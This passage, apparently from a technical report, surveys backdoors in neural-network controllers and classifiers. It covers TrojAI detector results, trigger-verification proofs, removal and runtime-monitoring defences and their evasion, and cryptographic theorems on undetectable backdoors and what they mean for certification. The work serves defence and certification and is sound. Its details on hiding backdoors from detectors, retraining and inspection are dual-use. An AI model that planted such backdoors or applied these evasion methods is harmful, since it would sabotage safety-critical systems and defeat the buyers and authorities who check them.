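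TrojAI tested detectors more thoroughly than any single study. Its organisers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, gave research teams some as examples, and tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Some detectors reconstructed triggers, while others looked for statistical anomalies in the weights.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In two grid-world rounds, where an agent chooses among a few moves, one team's trigger reconstruction scored 1.00. The averages for three reinforcement learning rounds were also high, but they include only detectors that passed a performance threshold.

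| Round | Task | Detectors included | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cross a grid with randomly placed hazards | 19 | 0.989 |
| September 2024 | Remember an object and find its match | 17 | 0.947 |
| October 2024 | Drive the wheeled vehicle | 8 | 0.950 |

The best team in the vehicle round averaged 0.999, so detection can work on a controller with continuous outputs. But the teams knew the task and usually had labelled examples of similar models. Some later rounds provided only one clean and one backdoored example, and a buyer with a single controller may not have even those.

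The detectors were also less accurate on more successful controllers, which are the ones buyers prefer. In the vehicle round, the detectors correctly classified 84 percent of the controllers that succeeded at least 98.5 percent of the time in one of the test environments, compared with 94 percent of the less successful controllers.

A detector with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one controller in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean controllers. Among 100,000 controllers, it would flag 95 with backdoors and 4,995 clean ones, so only about one flagged controller in 54 would have a backdoor. A flag would justify a closer look but not be enough to accuse a supplier.

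Detectors may also struggle with a backdoor that works only some of the time. A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of cars. The TrojAI teams tested detectors on language models with less reliable backdoors. On one set of models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. On another, with only 12 weaker models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 did much worse, the worst of them close to guessing.

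### Proving that no small trigger exists

Pham and Sun tried to prove that a network has no backdoor of a limited kind. They considered triggers that cover a fixed patch of 9 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit and appear in the same place on every image. For 51 networks and ten possible target digits, they checked whether any such patch could make the network read all of 100 chosen images as the target. They excluded images that the network misread or read as the target without the patch. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no such patch exists.

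These proofs do not exclude a patch that works on 99 of the 100 images. Pham and Sun therefore developed a second method that combines proofs with random sampling. If a trigger works on a share θ of all images, it works on every image in a random set of K with a probability of about θᴷ. The backdoor is therefore absent if

share of random sets on which no allowed trigger works > 1 − θᴷ

For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the right-hand side is 0.41, so the verifier has to succeed on more than 41 percent of the sets. A statistical test keeps the risk of a wrong conclusion small. With these settings, Pham and Sun verified three of six small networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Verifying the larger of these networks took several hours each.

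The method also recovered the planted patch in all 33 networks where the backdoor worked well enough to test. In one network that nobody had tampered with, it found patches that worked at least 80 percent of the time for two digits. These patches are further examples of natural Trojans.

Such a proof would leave large gaps for a controller. It could rule out triggers that work at least 90 percent of the time but still allow one that works 85 percent of the time, and a single success can be fatal. These proofs also assume a patch of fixed size and position, whereas a mark on an obstacle grows and moves across the camera image as the car approaches.

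### Removing a backdoor or catching it in use

If a buyer suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger, the simplest remedy is to fine-tune the network by retraining it on clean data. Riaño and colleagues tried this on the reaching arm. Its success rate without the trigger rose slightly to 81 percent, but with the trigger present it still succeeded only 8 percent of the time. The attacker could therefore still stop the arm from doing its job, but had lost precise control, since the share of triggered steps in which the arm closely followed the attacker's chosen action fell from 95 to 39 percent.

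Fine-tuning helped the walking robot even less. Afterward, the robot scored 946 points normally and 24 with the trigger, and it followed the attacker's action at every triggered step. Much more aggressive retraining removed the backdoor but lowered the robot's score to about 650 to 670 points, with or without the trigger. When little clean data was available, the same retraining ruined both clean and backdoored models. Removing neurons that seemed suspicious had a similar trade-off. On the arm, the most effective setting that Riaño and colleagues list cut the normal success rate to 32 percent.

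TrojAI measured this trade-off with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × P′/P

Here A and P are the attack's success rate and the network's normal performance before the repair, and A′ and P′ are the same quantities after it. A repair that halves the attack's success rate and keeps 90 percent of the performance scores 0.45. By this measure, the gentle repair of the walking robot would score zero, and the aggressive one about 0.7. In TrojAI's tests, one method scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers, but the best entry for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

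Instead of modifying the network, a buyer can monitor for the trigger during operation. One method, STRIP, blends each camera image with several clean ones and checks whether the controller's response stays suspiciously constant. On the arm, its AUC was 1.00 (perfect detection) for a conspicuous trigger but only 0.72 for a fainter one. Riaño and colleagues built a faster version that scored 1.00 on both. When they adapted the attack to evade this version, its AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, and the trigger still took control in 96 percent of the episodes in which it appeared.

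Even with a perfect detector, a controller must still act. An image classifier can refuse to label a suspicious photograph, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to brake, steer or carry on. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the system still needs a safe fallback until new observations arrive.

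## The theory of undetectable backdoors and its meaning for certification

Experiments can show only how particular detectors perform against particular backdoors, and someone may always build a better detector or a better-hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every detector that anyone could run in a reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

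Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to judge loan applications. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on applications it has withheld from the company, but this test can't show whether the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training. Honest training produces a network h. Dishonest training produces a network h̃ and a secret key. With the key, an attacker can take any input and find another one close to it that gets a different answer. A tester T is any program that examines a network and then accepts or rejects it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

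|P(T accepts h) − P(T accepts h̃)| ≤ ε

where ε shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size n of the problem grows. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it even with access to the network's complete description, including every weight.

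A network with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as one trained without a backdoor, because otherwise a tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. A good score on independent test data, which both EASA and the FAA want to see, is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor.

### The theorems of 2022

The black-box theorem applies to every method of training a classifier. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by queries. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient program can find a single input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree, even if it can read the weights. Reading the weights may still reveal that someone has added something to the network, because the theorem does not guarantee that the addition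 is hidden.

The black-box backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means examples of triggered inputs do not help anyone else make new ones. Investigators who recovered the inputs from one attack could block those inputs, but could not use them to find other triggered inputs.

The white-box theorems are much narrower, covering only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the weights after it. In one family, called random Fourier features, the neurons apply a cosine, and the backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. In the other family, the neurons are ReLUs, and the proof relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one unknown direction than in others.

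In both families the tester may see all the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. The trainer can follow the agreed program on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing the random numbers. Reviewing the data therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, whereas in the earlier aviation example a dishonest employee hid it in the training data, where a reviewer had some chance of noticing it.

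The triggers can also be very small. For the cosine networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a change of about d^ε is enough, where d is the number of inputs and ε can be any small positive number. They compare this with the vulnerability to changes of about √d that high-dimensional geometry makes unavoidable in any classifier. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, while d^0.1 is about 2.

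### How firm the assumptions are

These theorems assume that certain problems are hard to solve, so a breakthrough on those problems could make some of the backdoors detectable. AI systems produced several breakthroughs in cryptography in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings don't undermine the black-box theorem, which requires only that some secure one-way function exists.

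In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods, at least for very large problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of some lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The 2022 theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so the new attack does not undermine it.

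The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a group of 10,000 are friends, and someone then secretly makes fewer than 100 of them all friends with each other. The conjecture is that, as the numbers grow, no efficient program can reliably tell such a network from a random one. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that the guarantee for ReLU networks is weaker than cryptographers normally require, because a tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero but not necessarily faster than every power of 1/n.

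### Extensions since 2022

The 2022 white-box theorems did not cover the deep networks used in practice. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the white-box guarantee to any training method, provided the trainer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how, and a supplier might say it needs this to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

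Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can be nearly undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and output far fewer numbers than it reads. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the pixel values of a camera image. If the first layer turns n inputs into m numbers, a tester's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is at most roughly √(m/n). For a million pixel values and 100 numbers, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

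Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets the key holder pair any input with a different one that produces almost the same output. The two outputs are much closer than anyone without the key could achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use such pairs to cause false alarms or missed detections. The danger for a controller is less clear, because two inputs that produce nearly the same command cause harm only if they call for different commands, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

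Two other studies from 2026 address ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves white-box undetectability for pre-trained networks, including vision transformers, under the sparse PCA assumption. The attack succeeded on at least 93 percent of triggered images in one standard dataset, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three well-known detectors, tested on nine combinations of network and dataset, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

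The proof compares the backdoored network with copies of the clean one that have random noise added to their weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such copies. Choudhary and colleagues justify the comparison by showing that the noisy copies give the same answers as the clean network, so a detector that never flags a network that has no backdoor must accept them despite their noisy weights. The objection still has some force, because a buyer could ask the supplier where the noise came from.

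Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern types of network with negligible loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can efficiently detect these backdoors. They also argue that every trained network already contains internal directions that an attacker can exploit, much like the natural Trojans that TrojAI's researchers described.

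| Study | Networks | What the tester may see | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | Everything | Worst-case lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Everything | Sparse PCA |
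| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, once obfuscated | Everything | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a compressing random first layer | Everything | None for undetectability; lattice problems to keep others from finding equally close pairs |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Everything | Sparse PCA, with noisy copies as the comparison |
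| Eggen and colleagues | Two modern image classifiers | Everything | Conjecture and experiments |

### The argument against certifying robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input alters its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying this. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some honest training method produces robust networks.
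2. An undetectable backdoor exists for that method. The backdoored networks look the same as the honest ones, but close to every input there is another that gets a different answer.
3. A certifier is a program that examines a network and accepts it as robust or refuses it. An efficient certifier is therefore also an efficient tester, so it accepts honest and backdoored networks almost equally often.
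4. A sound certifier never accepts a backdoored network, because a backdoored network is not robust.
5. An efficient, sound certifier therefore accepts honest networks with a probability of at most ε, which is almost never.

If an efficient certifier passes 990 out of 1,000 honest networks, it will also pass about 990 out of 1,000 backdoored ones. A sound certifier must therefore either reject nearly all networks of both kinds or take infeasibly long to run.

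The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the first two premises are both true in a given setting. They are both true when the certifier can only query the network, because the black-box theorem applies to every training method, including any that produces robust networks.

The case is weaker for a certifier that reads the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its holder no advantage, because an efficient program can do better without it. This seems to undermine the first premise for that family. Suppose such a program finds a small change to an input that alters a backdoored network's answer, which anyone can confirm by running the network on both inputs. If the program regularly succeeded on backdoored networks and failed on honest ones, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules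 out. It must therefore succeed on honest networks too, so they were not robust either.

The statistically undetectable backdoors raise a similar problem. Nearly all honest networks of that kind also contain the close pairs of inputs, but nobody knows how to find them. A certifier that required the absence of such pairs would be right to refuse both the honest and the backdoored network. The dishonest supplier differs from the honest one in knowing a pair, and a certifier cannot detect that knowledge by examining the network.

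For a certifier with full access, the argument applies most clearly to obfuscated networks. Obfuscating a robust network preserves its behaviour, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a backdoored network can look the same as the obfuscated one. An authority can avoid this case by refusing to certify obfuscated networks.

### Why a completed proof still stands

None of this invalidates a sound verifier's completed proof. A proof that the braking network always brakes in some region is about the function the network computes, so it holds whether an honest engineer or a saboteur chose the weights.

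The theorems limit how often a fast, sound verifier can succeed on certain kinds of network. The verifier will usually time out or return "unknown" on these networks, whether or not they have a backdoor. A timeout is therefore a reason to withhold approval, but it isn't evidence that the supplier cheated.

Conversely, if an efficient, sound verifier proves a property for most of the networks that an honest training method produces, then no undetectable backdoor for that method can regularly break the property, because the verifier's failure to prove it would distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. Verifiers can now prove or disprove the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks within minutes, so anyone hiding a backdoor in such a network would have to place its effects outside the properties that engineers check, or exploit differences between the verified network and the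 deployed one.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Such NP-completeness results concern the worst cases, whereas the undetectability theorems concern typical networks because they compare the networks that honest and dishonest training usually produce.

### Controllers with few inputs

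These theorems concern classifiers, or networks that turn high-dimensional data into other numbers. None of them deals with controllers or closed loops, so whether they apply to controllers is a matter of inference. That seems to depend mainly on the number of inputs.

A backdoor probably cannot stay hidden from testers in the braking network that reads only distance and speed. If each reading has 16 bits, the network has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tries a million per second can run them all in 72 minutes, so even a tester limited to queries can learn the whole function. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe what happens as the problem grows. With five 16-bit inputs, the same exhaustive test would take 38 billion years, so engineers would need a verifier instead.

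Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, explain why verification can be feasible when a network has few inputs. They prove that for networks with one hidden layer, and for one other type, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed. Each neuron in the hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and within each piece the network is linear and so quick to check. With 300 neurons, there are at most about 45,000 pieces for two inputs and 20 billion for five. For the 39 inputs of the InnoCube satellite's controller, the limit is about 10⁴⁹. Practical verifiers avoid listing all the pieces, but additional inputs can still quickly make a complete check infeasible.

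*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that, in general, no algorithm could be much faster than such enumeration. That conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it separately. The 2025 paper's argument therefore no longer rules out much faster verification, but the new algorithms do not yet provide it. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every problem that could fit in a computer's memory.

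The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't apply to most small controllers, because it requires a first layer with far fewer outputs than inputs. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network, for example, turns five inputs into 50 numbers. The guarantee of Choudhary and colleagues, however, concerns inner layers, which may be wide even in a controller with few inputs. Someone inspecting the weights might therefore miss something hidden in those layers. But engineers would not have to find it if they could prove that the network brakes whenever it should.

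Controllers that use cameras are much closer to the networks in these studies. A network that recognises obstacles in the car's camera images is an image classifier with thousands of inputs, and a supplier could plausibly plant in it a backdoor of the kind Choudhary and colleagues describe. Controllers with tens of inputs lie in between, and neither the theorems nor current verifiers establish what a dishonest supplier could hide in one.

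### Verified training and retraining

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting a network can try to control how the network is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified training, in which the supplier gives a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The buyer can check the proof with far less work than the training took.

Such a proof is not enough if the supplier chooses the random numbers, because the supplier can plant the white-box backdoors through that choice alone. The 2022 paper gives three ways to deal with this. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly by a method that works if at least one server is honest.

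Verified training has two main limits. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. More seriously, the method works only when the supplier provides nothing but computing power. If the supplier also chooses the data, the network design and the training program, as a specialist company normally would, the proof shows only that it followed its own procedure, which may introduce the harm. In reinforcement learning, that procedure also includes the simulator, the reward and every random choice made during exploration.

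The buyer can instead train the network again, or have a trusted organisation do it. This protects against a supplier that altered the weights or the random numbers. It doesn't help if the data or the simulator are corrupt, or if the new network starts from a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor. Many buyers hired a supplier because they lacked the computers or expertise to train a network themselves. Cost may be a smaller obstacle for controllers than for image or language models, which are usually much larger. The new network would also need its own tests and proofs.

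### Adding noise and further training

In randomised evaluation, the machine runs the unmodified network on several slightly altered copies of each input and averages the outputs. For networks that output a number in a limited range, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging gives almost the same output for any two inputs much closer together than a chosen distance σ, even if someone trained the network maliciously. If the correct output varies smoothly with the input, averaging reduces accuracy only slightly. A braking command is a number in a limited range, so the theorem may suit controllers better than classifiers.

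Its main limit is that an attacker who knows σ can prepare a trigger that changes the input by more than σ. A painted mark that fills a quarter of the camera image changes the image greatly, but people on the road may not find it suspicious. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the network's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average stable but wrong. Suppose the backdoor releases the brakes whenever the distance is between 20 and 22 metres. In the middle of that range, averaging over distances within 10 centimetres of the reading hardly changes the command.

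Averaging also blurs commands that ought to change sharply. If a network should switch from no braking to full braking at 27 metres, averaging evenly over distances within one metre makes it start braking gently at 28 metres and brake fully only at 26. The designer has to allow for that in the safety margin.

The buyer could also try to erase the backdoor by training the network further on clean data. However, the 2022 paper proves that for any network there is another of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs and does not change under ordinary gradient-based training, whatever the goal of the training. A supplier could therefore deliver a backdoor that survives any amount of such retraining, although the buyer would probably notice that the weights had not changed and ask why. In 2022 it was still an open question whether the white-box undetectable backdoors could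 be made to survive in the same way. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, further training weakened the attack only in some cases.

### Removal without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) begin by observing that people wash their hands to remove germs without first checking for them. A method that removed backdoors from networks in the same way would not need to detect them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that should add numbers but gets 15 percent of inputs wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives the original question. If its errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct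 after enough repetitions.

A similar trick could work for the car in the crosswind, whose ideal steering command is −2x₀ + x₁. For readings x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2, the right command is 0. The machine could split this state into a random state (0.4, −1) and the remainder (0.6, 3), and run the network on each. The ideal answers are −1.8 and 1.8, which add up to 0. If (1, 2) were the trigger, the network would never receive it. But a real network only approximates the formula, and the errors in its two answers can add up. The proof that the car stays on the road allows an error of less than 1.25, so the designer would need either a more accurate network or more repetitions.

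Goldwasser and colleagues prove their methods secure for three classes of task, in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function (shallow decision trees are one example). The proofs make assumptions only about the task, so they hold however the maker has tampered with the network. The method corrects one answer at a time for the linear and polynomial classes, and produces a complete clean network for the Fourier-heavy class. None of the methods requires access to the weights.

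These conditions are hard for a controller to meet, though the 2024 paper also shows that some assumption about the task is unavoidable. A braking rule that switches from no braking to full braking at a certain distance, for example, is neither linear nor close to a simple polynomial. Where the right command is known to be nearly linear, engineers may not need a neural network at all. The guarantee is also about average accuracy. It ensures that a backdoor makes almost no difference to the corrected answers, but some of those answers may still be wrong, and one wrong command can cause a collision. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real networks in the future.

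### What an authority could ask for

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. An approval authority that accepted this conclusion would give little weight to a supplier's report that its detectors had found no backdoor. It could ask for other evidence, and published proposals already describe most of what it would need.

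The authority could require the supplier to deliver the complete network in readable form, with its training program and data. This would exclude the obfuscated networks in which backdoors are, in theory, hardest to detect, and let others repeat the training, but it would not expose every backdoor.

It could also require random numbers that the supplier did not choose. Most simply, the supplier would fix the data and the training program, and the authority would then issue a seed, a number from which a standard program generates all the others. The order matters because a supplier that knew the seed in advance might adapt the data or the training program to it. An independent laboratory could repeat the training of a small controller from these records and compare the resulting weights with the supplier's. For a large network, the supplier could provide a proof of training once such proofs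 become practical.

Training proofs and the digital signatures that protect training records also depend on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI support a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which the newly found weaknesses do not affect. CIRG recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken cryptographic scheme quickly. This matters for a controller that may stay in service for decades, because its training records need to remain trustworthy that whole time.

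Where a controller has few inputs, the authority could ask for proofs of its safety properties and check them with its own verifier. For a network that reads camera images, it could ask the supplier to assume that a backdoor exists and show how the machine stays safe when someone activates the backdoor. For the braking car, the supplier could point to a backup controller with its own radar. Choudhary and colleagues likewise urge researchers to work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them.
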